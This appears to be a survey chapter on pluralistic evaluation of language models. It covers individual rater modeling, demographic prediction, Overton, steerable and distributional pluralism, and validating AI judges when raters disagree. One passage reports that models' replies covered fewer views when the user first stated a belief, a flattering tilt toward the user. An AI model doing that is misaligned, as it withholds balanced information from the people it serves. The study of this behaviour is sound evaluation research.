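Var(δ) is again the variance from lasting differences between people, and Var(e) is the variance from noise. In the New York retests of strength, these were about 30% and 34% of the total variance. The weight therefore rises from 0.47 after one rating to 0.78 after four, so we rely less on other people's ratings as a person rates the same thing more often.

The winning weight was lower than 0.47, probably because the task was harder. The forests had to predict ratings of molecules outside their training data, so they had to learn from at most 407 other molecules how the difference between one person's ratings and the panel's depends on chemistry. The patterns people share are easier to learn because all 49 people's ratings provide evidence about them.

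The weight of 0.2 depends on the noise in the ratings, how similarly people perceive smells and how much data there is per person, so it doesn't mean that 20% of smell is personal. With more ratings from each person, the best weight would probably be higher. It might also differ between people, since the panel's average is less useful for someone with unusual receptors. Still, 0.2 did better than 0, so the personal ratings must have contained some useful information.

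### How food companies find groups with similar tastes

A food company can sell three or four kinds of sauce, but it can't develop one for each customer. Food scientists therefore look for segments, which are groups of people who like the same products.

One common method is preference mapping. People taste the same set of products and say how much they like each one. The analyst subtracts each person's average, so that generous raters don't form a group of their own, and then looks for the patterns that explain most of the remaining differences. These patterns give a map on which products liked by the same people are close together. Each person appears as an arrow pointing towards the products they prefer, and people whose arrows point the same way form a segment. In another version, a trained panel first describes how sweet, thick or sour each product is. The analyst builds the map from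 these descriptions and then finds where each person's favorites lie on it. This version also suggests what a segment likes about a product.

The psychologist Howard Moskowitz grouped people by the level of an ingredient or quality that they liked best. Liking often rises with sweetness up to a point and then falls. If *x* is the level of some quality, a simple curve for person *i* is

L<sub>i</sub>(x) = h<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>(x − x<sub>i</sub>*)²

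The person's liking peaks at h<sub>i</sub> when *x* equals x<sub>i</sub>*, and c<sub>i</sub> determines how quickly it falls on either side. The analyst estimates x<sub>i</sub>* for each person and groups people whose estimates are similar.

Suppose half of a company's customers like a sauce best when its chunkiness is 2 out of 10, and the other half when it is 8. Each group's liking peaks at 100 and falls by twice the square of the distance from its ideal chunkiness. Average liking is highest at a chunkiness of 5, where everyone gives the sauce 82. If the company made two sauces, one at 2 and one at 8, each could score 100 with its own customers. Moskowitz's best-known project, for the spaghetti sauce brand Prego in the 1980s, found something similar. Some people liked plain sauce, some liked it spicy, and others wanted it extra chunky, which hardly any American brand offered at the time.

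A clustering algorithm divides people into segments even when no real segments exist. If 100 people rated ten products by rolling dice, an algorithm set to find two groups would still return two, and their average ratings would differ because the algorithm groups people with similar ratings. To check that segments are real, an analyst can form them using half of the products and see whether they predict who likes the other half. Retesting the same people shows whether they stay in the same segment, and testing new ones shows whether the segments exist outside the original panel.

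### Models of individual raters

Language researchers started modeling individual raters more recently. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reviews this work. In 2021 Kanclerz and colleagues found that a model given even a few of a person's answers about highly controversial texts could make significantly better predictions than a model that treats everyone alike. In 2022 Davani and colleagues compared three designs: a separate model for each rater, one model that outputs all the raters' answers together, and a shared model with a small separate part for each rater.

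The same year, Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning. Their system predicts how each rater would judge a comment, and the developer chooses who sits on the "jury" whose predicted verdict counts. For example, a forum for new mothers could give mothers most of the seats. Developers must still decide whose views should count, but jury learning makes that choice explicit, whereas a majority vote depends on who happened to be recruited.

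When a model predicts individual people's ratings, an evaluator has to decide how to average its scores. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of one person's 900 comment ratings and 50% of another person's 100. Its accuracy over all 1,000 ratings is 86%, but the average of its accuracies for the two people is 70%.

Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) report both kinds of average in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*. They trained a small network to adjust a shared language model to each rater, and compared the adjusted model with AART, an earlier model of individual raters, and with a model trained only on majority answers. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms. Each cell shows the average over raters, then the score over all ratings.

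| Dataset | Majority answers only | AART | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (334 raters) | 66.8 / 72.0 | 69.7 / 77.4 | 70.2 / 78.1 |
| Irony (74 raters) | 58.6 / 60.2 | 59.7 / 66.2 | 53.2 / 65.1 |
| Toxic tweets (819 raters) | 68.6 / 72.0 | 71.1 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 76.2 |

On toxic tweets, AART is better by one average and the new method is better by the other. On irony, the new method improves on ignoring individuals altogether by only one of the two averages. The average over raters is the better choice if the aim is to serve everyone equally well, because people who rated a lot don't dominate it. But it is also noisier, because each person's score can rest on few ratings (only about 14 tweets per person in the toxicity data).

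On a fourth dataset, of hate speech about Brexit, the majority model had a higher F1 score than the two models of individual raters it was compared with. Ignatev and colleagues explain that most raters in such datasets agree with the majority on most items, so predicting only the majority's answer is easier and usually right. As in the DREAM contest, a good score for predicting individuals may mostly reflect what they have in common.

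### Past answers or demographics?

Developers often know a user's age or country before they know anything about the user's opinions, so it would be useful if such facts predicted a person's judgments. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, is well suited to testing whether they do. It contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by people from varied demographic groups, and it records who gave each rating. In one part, 104 people judged nearly all of the same 350 conversations, so researchers can compare groups on the same items.

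In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used this part of DICES and four other datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict each person's ratings. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

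When the model predicted known raters' answers to new texts, demographics helped a little and the rater's ID helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no real difference. When the model predicted new raters' answers, neither helped. An ID can't help with a rater who wasn't in the training data, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to people's judgments.

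Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had mainly improved predictions for raters whose combination of characteristics was unique and therefore identified them individually. Even a few characteristics can single someone out. Six age bands, two genders, five races and four levels of education make 240 combinations, more than twice the number of raters in that part of DICES. Evaluators who want to know whether demographics are informative should therefore test their models on people who were not in the training data.

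A person's earlier answers help a model predict their other answers, even if the model was not trained on that person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a model either some of a rater's previous answers, the rater's demographics, or a "value profile", a short description of the rater's values that another language model had written after reading the answers. They measured how much each description reduced the cross-entropy of predictions about people who were not in the model's training data.

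On all four large datasets, people's previous answers significantly improved the predictions. Value profiles, which people can read and correct, kept more than 70% of the useful information in those answers. Demographics added little, except on OpinionQA, where knowing someone's political affiliation unsurprisingly helps.

Social media data support the same conclusion. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compared kinds of personal information that Reddit users had revealed, to see which best predicted their verdicts on other people's behavior. Demographics were the most useful kind, but five of the user's earlier comments on similar matters worked better than demographics, and better than many or all of the user's posts.

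A few answers can therefore be enough if they are about items that people disagree on. In the example with ten odorants, one answer about either divided odorant is enough to predict a person's opinion of the other, while their opinions of the eight that everyone agrees about don't help identify their group. This is probably why Kanclerz and colleagues did well with controversial texts. Ignatev, Li and colleagues, one of the leading teams in LeWiDi-2025, predicted each rater's answers from ten of their earlier ones.

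Sorensen and colleagues also used value profiles to find segments of raters, much like those in food science. They generated 100 candidate profiles and chose the few that best predicted the training raters' answers when each rater was assigned to one of them. They then assigned new raters to segments using some of each rater's answers and predicted the rest, which tested the segments on both new people and new items. On DICES, two segments kept 60% of the useful information about individuals, and eight did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. The segments also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

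These results suggest that most raters in DICES follow one of a few patterns. But a pattern may reflect a rating habit, such as calling anything doubtful unsafe, rather than a set of values. For hate speech and a large collection of moral judgments, dividing raters into segments preserved much less of the information, perhaps because people's views on these subjects don't fall into a few types.

### What group labels can and cannot predict

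In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that demographics only weakly predict individuals' judgments. They estimated that the most predictive characteristic explained 1.7% of the variation between people judging the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (comments from Reddit) and 6.2% in D3CODE, which covers 21 countries. Using the most predictive characteristic in DICES to predict ratings would reduce the typical error by less than 1%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Region also explained less than a tenth of the variance in how people rate smells.

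A real difference between groups can be of little help in predicting what an individual likes. Suppose the two-group panel consists of 50 women, 33 of whom like the odorant, and 50 men, 27 of whom like it. The gap is 12 percentage points, but gender explains only 1.5% of the variance in liking. The best guess for any man or woman is that they like the smell, so a model is right about 60 of the 100 people whether or not it is given their gender.

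Yet a perfume company with thousands of customers would notice the gap. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies disagreed about whether demographics help. If a model predicts the average answer of *n* people, its expected squared error is

(the model's own error) + σ² / n

Here σ² is the variance that demographics can't explain, about 0.24 for yes-or-no answers that split 60 to 40. If demographics reduce the model's own error by 0.01, the improvement is hard to see next to 0.24 when the model is scored against one person. It is easy to see when the model is scored against an average over 81 people, the typical number per item in their DICES data, because averaging reduces the unexplained variance to about 0.003.

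Their experiments fit this account. They tested language models with and without information about the raters' backgrounds. Models trained for the task predicted individuals slightly worse with this information than without it, but the squared error for group averages fell from 0.198 to about 0.18. The error for the average over everyone fell from 0.120 to 0.075 when the model also reasoned about how a rater's background might affect their reaction.

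Mentioning a particular person's background apparently made the models predict near-unanimous agreement less often. Without demographics, they predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would find the text offensive, but this was true of only 17% of the texts. With demographics, they predicted it for about 26%. This change improves predictions of averages even if a model has no information about how a group differs, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had much information about the groups.

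Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether models could tell when a group would react to a text differently from how it usually does. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would be offended by a post on a historically sensitive topic, although the Japanese raters were generally less likely to call texts offensive. Across the whole test, however, the best method beat chance by less than four percentage points.

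### Stereotypes, tiny groups and privacy

The Japanese example also shows how such predictions can go wrong. Another Japanese rater might not care about that topic, but the model would have had the same reason to predict offense. Wang and colleagues warn that group labels can introduce stereotypes and that a model's written reasoning may repeat them. A system that hides posts from people because of their nationality would misjudge many of them. Scoring only group averages would not expose this error, because a model can predict an average perfectly while treating all members of the group as identical.

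Small groups also cause a statistical problem, because a handful of people can easily misrepresent their group. POPQUORN has fewer than nine ratings per comment, so dividing them by age or race often leaves only one or two people per group. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a comment offensive. An evaluator would need around 390 people from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Fewer people are enough to measure a group's general tendency over many comments, but an evaluator who claims that a model gets a minority's view of a specific comment wrong should say how many people that view comes from.

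Describing people more precisely makes the groups smaller, until eventually a group contains one person. Anyone who knows that person's age, race, gender and education could then find all their ratings. Past answers are sensitive too, since judgments about moral questions can reveal someone's politics or religion. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using segments partly to avoid inferring a profile for each individual. Evaluators need rater IDs to score predictions for individuals and check who disagrees consistently, but they can replace names with random codes, publish broad age bands instead of exact ages, and leave out characteristics that don't improve predictions.

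### Do the errors fall on unusual votes?

Sometimes an evaluator knows who made each judgment, but the model isn't given that information. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) proposes a way to use it in evaluation. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part. For example, someone might tweet that they won't get vaccinated because they want children, without saying that they think vaccines cause infertility. Five people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an enthymeme, and they disagreed on 37% of the tweets.

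Pastor and Oostdijk calculate two numbers for each vote. The model's surprise is

s<sub>ij</sub> = |v<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>|

where v<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if rater *j* saw an enthymeme in tweet *i* and 0 otherwise, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of an enthymeme according to the model. The other number is how unusual the vote was for that rater:

d<sub>ij</sub> = 1 − P<sub>j</sub>(v<sub>ij</sub> given the other four votes)

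P<sub>j</sub> is how often the rater casts the same vote on other tweets when the other four people are split in the same way. The score is the rank correlation between *s* and *d*. It is high if the model's largest errors are on votes that were unusual for the people who cast them.

The raters differed in how often they dissented. When the other four agreed, one person voted against them 16.5% of the time and another only 1.4%. A lone dissent is more unusual from the second person (*d* is about 0.99) than from the first (0.84). The second person's dissent may also be more likely to be a slip, though Pastor and Oostdijk stress that an unusual vote isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who rarely dissents may have a particularly good reason when they do.

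The best of the five systems, which predicts how the votes will be distributed, scored 0.239 on the new metric, and a system trained on majority answers scored 0.112. Another system scored 0.205, although its simple F1 score was nearly the same as the best system's.

However, a model could get a positive score just by predicting the majority. When four people agree, a fifth vote that matches theirs has a *d* of no more than 0.17, and a dissenting vote has a *d* of at least 0.84, whoever cast it. Such a model's surprise will be high for dissenting votes and low for the others, so it will correlate with *d* even if all five people have the same habits. Comparing only the lone dissents with one another would be a stricter test, because the remaining differences in *d* would come from the raters.

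## What does pluralistic evaluation ask of a model's reply?

Distributions and per-person scores show how well a model predicts people's judgments, but most people who use a chatbot want an answer. If they ask how an odorant smells, or whether their city should close more streets to cars, the reply may leave out views that many people hold. Pluralistic evaluation tests whether a model represents a range of reasonable views or can adapt to them.

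### Three ideals

Taylor Sorensen, who also led the work on value profiles and Spectrum Tuning, helped to define three ideals that such an evaluation should look for in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

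| Ideal | What the evaluator measures | Whose judgments matter | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Share of reasonable views that a reply covers | People who hold each view | 1.0, with no unsupported views added |
| Steerable | How faithfully replies reflect a requested view | People who hold that view, or experts on it | A faithful reply for every view the evaluator allows |
| Distributional | Distance between the model's answers and a population's | A sample of that population | 0 |

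Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, illustrates three kinds of pluralistic reply with the question of whether governments should moderate social media. An Overton reply mentions that many people object because of free speech, others accept moderation to prevent terrorism, and a few want it to reduce misinformation. A steered reply argues for whichever of these views the user requested. A distributionally pluralistic model might say yes, citing public safety, 45% of the time and no, citing free speech, 32% of the time.

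The Overton ideal depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Evaluators can add restrictions, such as excluding dangerous advice. If an answer can be conclusively verified, it is correct, and a reply does not need to present alternatives.

### Counting views on the two-group panel

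Suppose someone asks a model how the two-group panel's odorant smells. The reply "It smells pleasant" covers one of the two views, so its coverage is 0.5, or 0.6 if the evaluator weights each view by the share of people who hold it. The reply "Most people find it pleasant, but a large minority find it foul" covers both views and scores 1.0 with or without weighting.

A model could also get full coverage by listing every conceivable opinion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with a second measure, validity:

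coverage = (views that both the reply and the raters express) / (views that the raters express)

validity = (views that both the reply and the raters express) / (views that the reply expresses)

The reply "Some people like it, some dislike it and some are indifferent" has a coverage of 1.0 but a validity of 0.67, because nobody on the panel was indifferent.

Both measures depend on how the evaluator groups the raters' answers. Suppose that, of the 40 people who dislike the odorant, 30 find it sweaty and 10 find it urine-like, while of the 60 who like it, some find it sweet and others floral. The table shows how the reply "It smells pleasant" scores under four ways of grouping the answers.

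| Views that count | Views covered | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, unpleasant | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 60% |
| Pleasant, sweaty, urine-like | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 60% |
| Sweet, floral, unpleasant | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 60% |
| Only views held by at least half of the panel | 1 of 1 (1.00) | 100% of the 60 whose view counts |

The same reply to the same people can therefore score from 0.33 to 1.0. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it removes the effect of splitting a view in two, but not the effect of ruling a view out as unreasonable. With this weighting, mentioning a small group's view also adds little to a model's score.

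Evaluators can't easily leave the grouping to a language model. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments from the debate site Kialo and discussions on Reddit. The models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants the other side a point before arguing against that side.

### Asking people whether a reply represents them

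The main test of the Overton ideal lets people define the views themselves. For Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 1,208 Americans, a sample representative of the country in age, gender, ethnicity and political party, each considered three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, and 45 concerned subjects such as work, religion and family. For each question, a participant:

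1. Wrote a short answer in their own words.
2. Read replies from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each one represented their perspective.
3. Voted on whether they agreed with at least ten other participants' answers.

An algorithm grouped people who had voted similarly, and each group counted as one view. A reply covered a view if that group's average rating was at least 4.

| | Views covered | People covered |
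|---|---|---|
| A reply that satisfied only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| The eight models' replies combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models covered fewer people than a reply that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may be because ratings in large groups are noisier. The threshold of 4 may be a better explanation, because small groups can reach it by luck. If everyone is equally likely to rate a reply 3 or 4, a group of one is covered half the time, but a group of ten is covered only if all ten people rate it 4, which happens about one time in a thousand.

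About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm could create a group of one. On diversity programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for covering one of four views, but only one participant (1.7%) held that view, and it is hard to call one person a significant part of the population.

The two scores can also differ widely, in either direction, so reporting only one would give a misleading impression of the replies. The same model covered four of eight views but only 7% of the people on whether Russia is an ally, and two of 13 views but 82% of the people on gay conversion therapy.

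The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion. People approved of 85% of the answers they judged from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the ranking of the models depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on the political questions and significantly fewer than average on the rest, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. Across all 60 questions, only Gemma's coverage differed significantly from the average.

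A score of 1.0 may also be unrealistic. When a reply presents six views, someone whose opinion gets one sentence may not feel that the reply mostly represents them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to present more views, uses an AI judge to estimate these ratings. The judge is instructed to give credit when a broader answer includes the person's view. This criterion is closer to the Overton ideal, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with those from the original question.

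Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested three newer models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how the participants would have rated them. o4-mini remained first with 0.36, followed by Grok-4 with 0.35, GPT-5.1 with 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.19. These models have since been replaced too, but the results don't suggest that more capable models cover more views.

### Comparing replies with what people write

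Evaluators can also collect opinions that people have already published. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) gathered about 1,200 Reddit threads on subjective questions for *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Their method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single claims, groups similar ones, and uses a model to check which groups of claims a reply expresses. Evaluators can then score a new model without recruiting anyone.

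A peer reviewer objected that this approach treats rare opinions mostly like popular ones and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues replied that they follow an established definition of Overton pluralism and would describe their results as specific to Reddit. The reviewers also wanted evidence that people perceive high-scoring replies as more pluralistic. Such evidence matters because a reply can mention a claim without presenting it in a way its supporters would recognize.

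Counting small claims can also make a model look more representative than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares AI-generated book reviews with human ones. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 write as different imagined people, its reviews covered 98% of the aspects human reviewers discussed. But all the models covered considerably fewer perspectives, meaning the ways reviewers combined these aspects. For example, a model might mention both the prose and the ending but never write as someone who loved one and hated the other.

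*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's output with individual human responses rather than with predefined categories. The evaluator doesn't have to group opinions, but must still decide how similar two responses need to be to count as a match.

### Testing whether a model can be steered

A model that changes its answer on request has not necessarily moved closer to the people it is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the improvement:

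improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

Here D is a distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a model gives the two-group panel's odorant a 5 by default. When asked to answer as one of the 40 people who dislike it, the model switches to 1, and the distance from that group's ratings falls from 3.75 to 0.25. When asked to answer as one of the 60 who like it, the model switches to 4, and the distance from their ratings rises from 0.33 to 0.67, so its answer gets worse even though it responded to the request.

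A good test also includes questions on which the groups agree. In the example with ten odorants, steering a model towards either group should change its answers about the two odorants the groups disagree on, but not about the other eight. If its answers about all ten change, some of those changes reflect differences that don't exist between the groups.

Many steerability tests use multiple-choice questions. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a model reads a scenario and picks the answer that best fits either a given value or the majority view of a demographic group. The majority-view task still uses a gold label, one for each group, so like NUTMEG it doesn't capture disagreement within a group.

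Other tests let an evaluator request a mixture of qualities. These tests require several possible replies to each question, with every reply labeled for each quality. No suitable benchmark existed, so *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) adapts two datasets, one about moral convictions and one about preferences between chatbot replies.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests how far instructions can steer a model's replies toward or away from a value. It uses 500 prompts and 32 values, with instructions ranging from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Some models were much easier to steer than others. For benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), replies stayed close to the default even when models were told to strongly reject these values.

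That counts against a model if the aim is to represent every possible outlook, but many developers would want a chatbot to resist becoming malevolent. Sorensen and colleagues accept that someone has to decide which views a model may adopt. Until an evaluator has decided, a higher steerability score isn't necessarily better.

Post-training affects how well a model can be steered, as well as the spread of its answers. Sorensen's dissertation reports that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adapting to people's subjective judgments. Base models adapt better but follow instructions poorly, which makes them less useful.

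Correct answers also don't prove that a model has adopted the requested view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines whether models follow an organization's policy when making decisions. In one field, models were about equally accurate even though some matched the policy's decision process much better than others. They might diverge on a new kind of case, where the policy's reasons matter more.

### Collecting preferences from many countries

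To steer a model towards the views of people in a particular country, an evaluator needs to know what those people think. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an influential attempt to collect preferences from around the world. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own opening messages, rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. PRISM links these ratings to each person's background and stated preferences, so researchers can study individuals as well as averages.

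PRISM covers 75 countries, but some have too few participants to serve as national samples. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer global dataset, points out that PRISM has nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. PRISM is also a poor source of Overton replies because the researchers told the models to answer in fewer than 50 words.

Wu and Bodhwani also note that people can't choose a view that none of the available replies expresses. Adding participants wouldn't fix this. If four models all recommend putting career before family, a rater who disagrees can only pick the least objectionable version. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that standard ways of collecting preferences cannot capture some preferences, and introduces the Community Alignment dataset to address this. Some of its participants wrote their own prompts about things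 that mattered to them, such as religion or family. PLURAL's researchers used only those prompts when comparing the two datasets, since they were the most likely to reveal people's values.

Some newer projects have far more participants but cover fewer countries. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the UK and the US evaluated 28 models. The researchers recruited them from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country, with an average of more than 1,000 people per group. In *compar:IA* (2026), Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report that a French government website had collected more than 250,000 votes on chatbot replies by February 2026. About 89% of its data is in French, a language that other preference datasets neglect.

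None of these votes directly measures how many views a reply covers. Someone may prefer a reply because it is clear or short, or because it agrees with them. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related subjects and found none that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism separately by country or subgroup. The Poole-Dayan study shows why separate tests matter. Its 45 nonpolitical questions came from PRISM's international participants, but only Americans supplied the views that counted as answers.

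### Vague replies and false balance

Critics worry that balanced replies can be empty. "People disagree about this smell" is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy the perfume. Asking people on both sides whether a reply represents them should catch this problem, since neither side would find its opinion there.

False balance is harder to catch, because "Some people like it and some don't" covers both views whether 40% or 1% of people dislike the smell. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so. This remedy has become more realistic, since the larger post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested estimated such shares better than a uniform guess. An evaluator would need to check the stated shares as well as whether the reply covers both views.

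A neutral tone doesn't make up for missing views, because a model can sound neutral while giving only a centrist answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models whose replies people judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). They describe this as a potential trade-off, but they compared only seven models. With so few, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

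### When steering becomes flattery

A model that adapts to its users may tell them what they want to hear. Mundada and colleagues found that replies covered fewer of the crowd's views when the user had stated their own belief. Someone who says they dislike car-free streets before asking about their effects may learn less about the case for them than someone who asks without giving an opinion.

Supporters of steering can reply that this user never asked for a one-sided answer. An evaluator can test this distinction by asking the same question neutrally, then after mentioning a belief, and then with a request to argue for that belief. The first two replies should cover about the same views, and only the third should take a side.

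A model should not grant every request, even an explicit one. Community Alignment does not recommend steering models to every preference. It treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step, which leaves open what a developer should do with that ability.

### When someone has to choose

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish describing what people think from deciding how to act on it. A model can describe people's views perfectly without helping much with the decision. A moderator must still either remove a post or leave it up, and a hotel can put only one scent in its lobby.

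Sorensen and colleagues propose a different kind of benchmark for such cases. It estimates how much each person would benefit from an option and combines these benefits with an explicit formula. If u<sub>i</sub> is the benefit to person *i* and there are *n* people, one family of formulas is

W = ((1/n) Σ u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

The number α sets how much extra weight goes to the people who benefit least. At α = 0, the formula is the ordinary mean. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts.

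Suppose the hotel must choose between the two-group panel's odorant and one that everybody rates 3, and we treat ratings as benefits:

| α | Two-group odorant | Odorant that everyone rates 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.69 | 3 |
| No limit | 1 | 3 |

The hotel should pick the divisive odorant if α is 0 and the bland one if α is 1, with the choice changing at just over 0.5. As with measures of error, data about the raters can't determine which α is right, but stating α makes the judgment explicit.

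The formula needs ratings that are comparable between people, and it also assumes that a gain for one person can make up for a loss to another. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers think some values can't be traded off this way. If so, such a benchmark does not apply.

### When the ideals conflict

A model can also satisfy one ideal by failing another. The table shows how three models would score if repeatedly asked how the two-group panel's odorant smells. The last column gives the total variation distance between each model's replies and the panel's verdicts, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible score).

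| Model's replies | Views covered per reply | People covered per reply | Distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pleasant" | 0.5 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Always describes both views | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| "Pleasant" 60% of the time, "unpleasant" 40% | 0.5 | 52% | 0 |

The second model fully meets the Overton ideal but gets the worst possible distributional score, because nobody on the panel gave an answer that described both views. The third model matches the panel's distribution of answers exactly, but each user sees only one of the two views.

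*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examines replies to open-ended questions and attributes most of the apparent loss of variety after post-training to two changes. Post-trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they write longer replies that combine information a base model would spread over several. For these questions, the models lost some distributional pluralism but became more Overton-pluralistic. A multiple-choice survey can't detect that gain because the model has to pick a single option.

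One model could still serve all three purposes if users said what they wanted, such as an overview, an argument for one side or a simulated survey response. The conflict is mainly over how it should reply when they don't. A researcher simulating a survey would want the third model in the table, but someone buying perfume as a gift would do better with the second, since the third has a 40% chance of replying only that the perfume smells bad.

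## Can an AI judge stand in for a divided panel?

Asking people whether a reply represents them is slow and expensive, so some evaluators use an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of human raters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini predict how their participants would have rated newer models' replies. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator has to show that the judge grades as people would, which is hard when people disagree.

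### How evaluators usually check a judge

Evaluators usually check an AI judge by having several people rate a sample of items and reducing their ratings to one gold label per item. The judge then rates the same items, and the evaluators report how often its ratings match the gold labels. If they match often enough, the judge rates everything else alone.

A judge can pass this check while ignoring a large minority. Suppose that, as in the two-group panel, 60 of 100 raters like each odorant in a set and 40 dislike it. A judge that always answers "pleasant" matches every gold label but contradicts 40% of the raters' answers. A judge that answers "pleasant" 60% of the time and "unpleasant" 40% has the same mix of answers as the panel but matches only 60% of the gold labels.

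Comparing distributions of answers instead of majority labels would favor the second judge. But even that comparison can be misleading if individual raters find more than one answer reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

### When one person accepts two answers

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which raters must pick a single answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a rater can then select "yes", "no" or both.

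They treat a forced answer as the result of three things. Each rater has a stable response set, the answers they would consistently accept when rating carefully. Through carelessness, they may select a different set. If they can give only one answer, they then have to pick one from their set. In symbols,

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters with each stable response set, E contains the probabilities of selecting a different set by mistake, and F contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a set. Most datasets record only O, the share of raters who give each forced answer.

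Suppose 100 people judge whether the comment "Nice work, genius" is toxic. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 40 think only "no" is, and 40 accept either answer because the comment could be friendly. When forced to choose, 36 of the 40 who accept either answer give the writer the benefit of the doubt and answer "no". The table compares these people with two judges that each rate the comment many times.

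| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Answers "yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| Judge A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| Judge B | 24% | 76% | 0% | 24% | 24% |

Judge A has the same response sets as the human raters but usually picks "yes" when both answers are reasonable. Its most common forced answer is therefore "yes", so it gets the gold label wrong. Judge B gets the gold label right and matches the raters' distribution of forced answers exactly, but it never accepts both answers.

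Suppose a website hides any comment that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic. The human raters and judge A would hide this one, but judge B would leave it up. The usual check would therefore select judge B, even though it makes the wrong decision.

Carelessness changes the forced answers too. If ten of the 40 people who accept either answer overlooked the friendly reading and selected only "yes", the number of forced "yes" answers would rise from 24 to 33.

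The forced answers alone don't show which of these situations occurred, because many mixtures of response sets can produce the same 24%. Guerdan and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the shares of raters who accept each answer. In the example, 60% of people accept "yes" and 80% accept "no". The squared differences from these shares add up to 0 for judge A and 0.13 for judge B.

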